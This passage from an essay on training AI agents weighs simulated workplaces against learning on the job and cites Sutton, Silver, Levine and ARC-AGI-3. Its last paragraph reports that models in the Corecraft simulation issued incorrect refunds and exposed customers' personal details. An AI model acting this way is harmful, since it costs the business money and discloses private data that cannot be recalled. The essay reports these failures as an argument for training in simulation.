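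Developers of simulated workplaces take a different approach, expecting practice in varied, realistic work to produce skills that carry over to other work. The Toolathlon gains are their best evidence for this. Neither Mehta and colleagues nor *WorkGenesis* claims that such training will produce general intelligence. The approach suits a model that already knows a good deal about offices from text and mainly needs practice at acting in them. Sutton strongly opposes the use of invented data. He and his former student Khurram Javed, who together founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience, call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

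Silver and Sutton still see a role for simulators. They count AlphaProof's work with a proof checker as experience, and they suggest that an agent looking for stronger materials could take its reward from a materials simulator. A proof checker contains every rule that matters, as a chess program does, and a good materials simulator contains many of them. But a simulated customer is based only on what a language model has learned about customers, and the studies with real users show that this leaves out a lot.

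For work with people, this favours those who think that agents will have to learn partly on the job, as Levine expects robots to. *ARC-AGI-3* gives another reason to expect slow progress. It argues that current models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. If so, each new field would need its own data and checker, which someone would have to pay for. The foundation wrote this in the spring, before Astra mastered its games, so it may have underestimated how well models can learn without such preparation. But the games gave Astra exact feedback, and customers often don't give agents feedback that precise.

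Training in simulation avoids the harm a model could do while learning on the job. Mehta and colleagues report that models in Corecraft have issued incorrect refunds and exposed customers' personal details, but the next attempt starts from a fresh copy of the simulated company. Although a real shop can recover the money, it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address.
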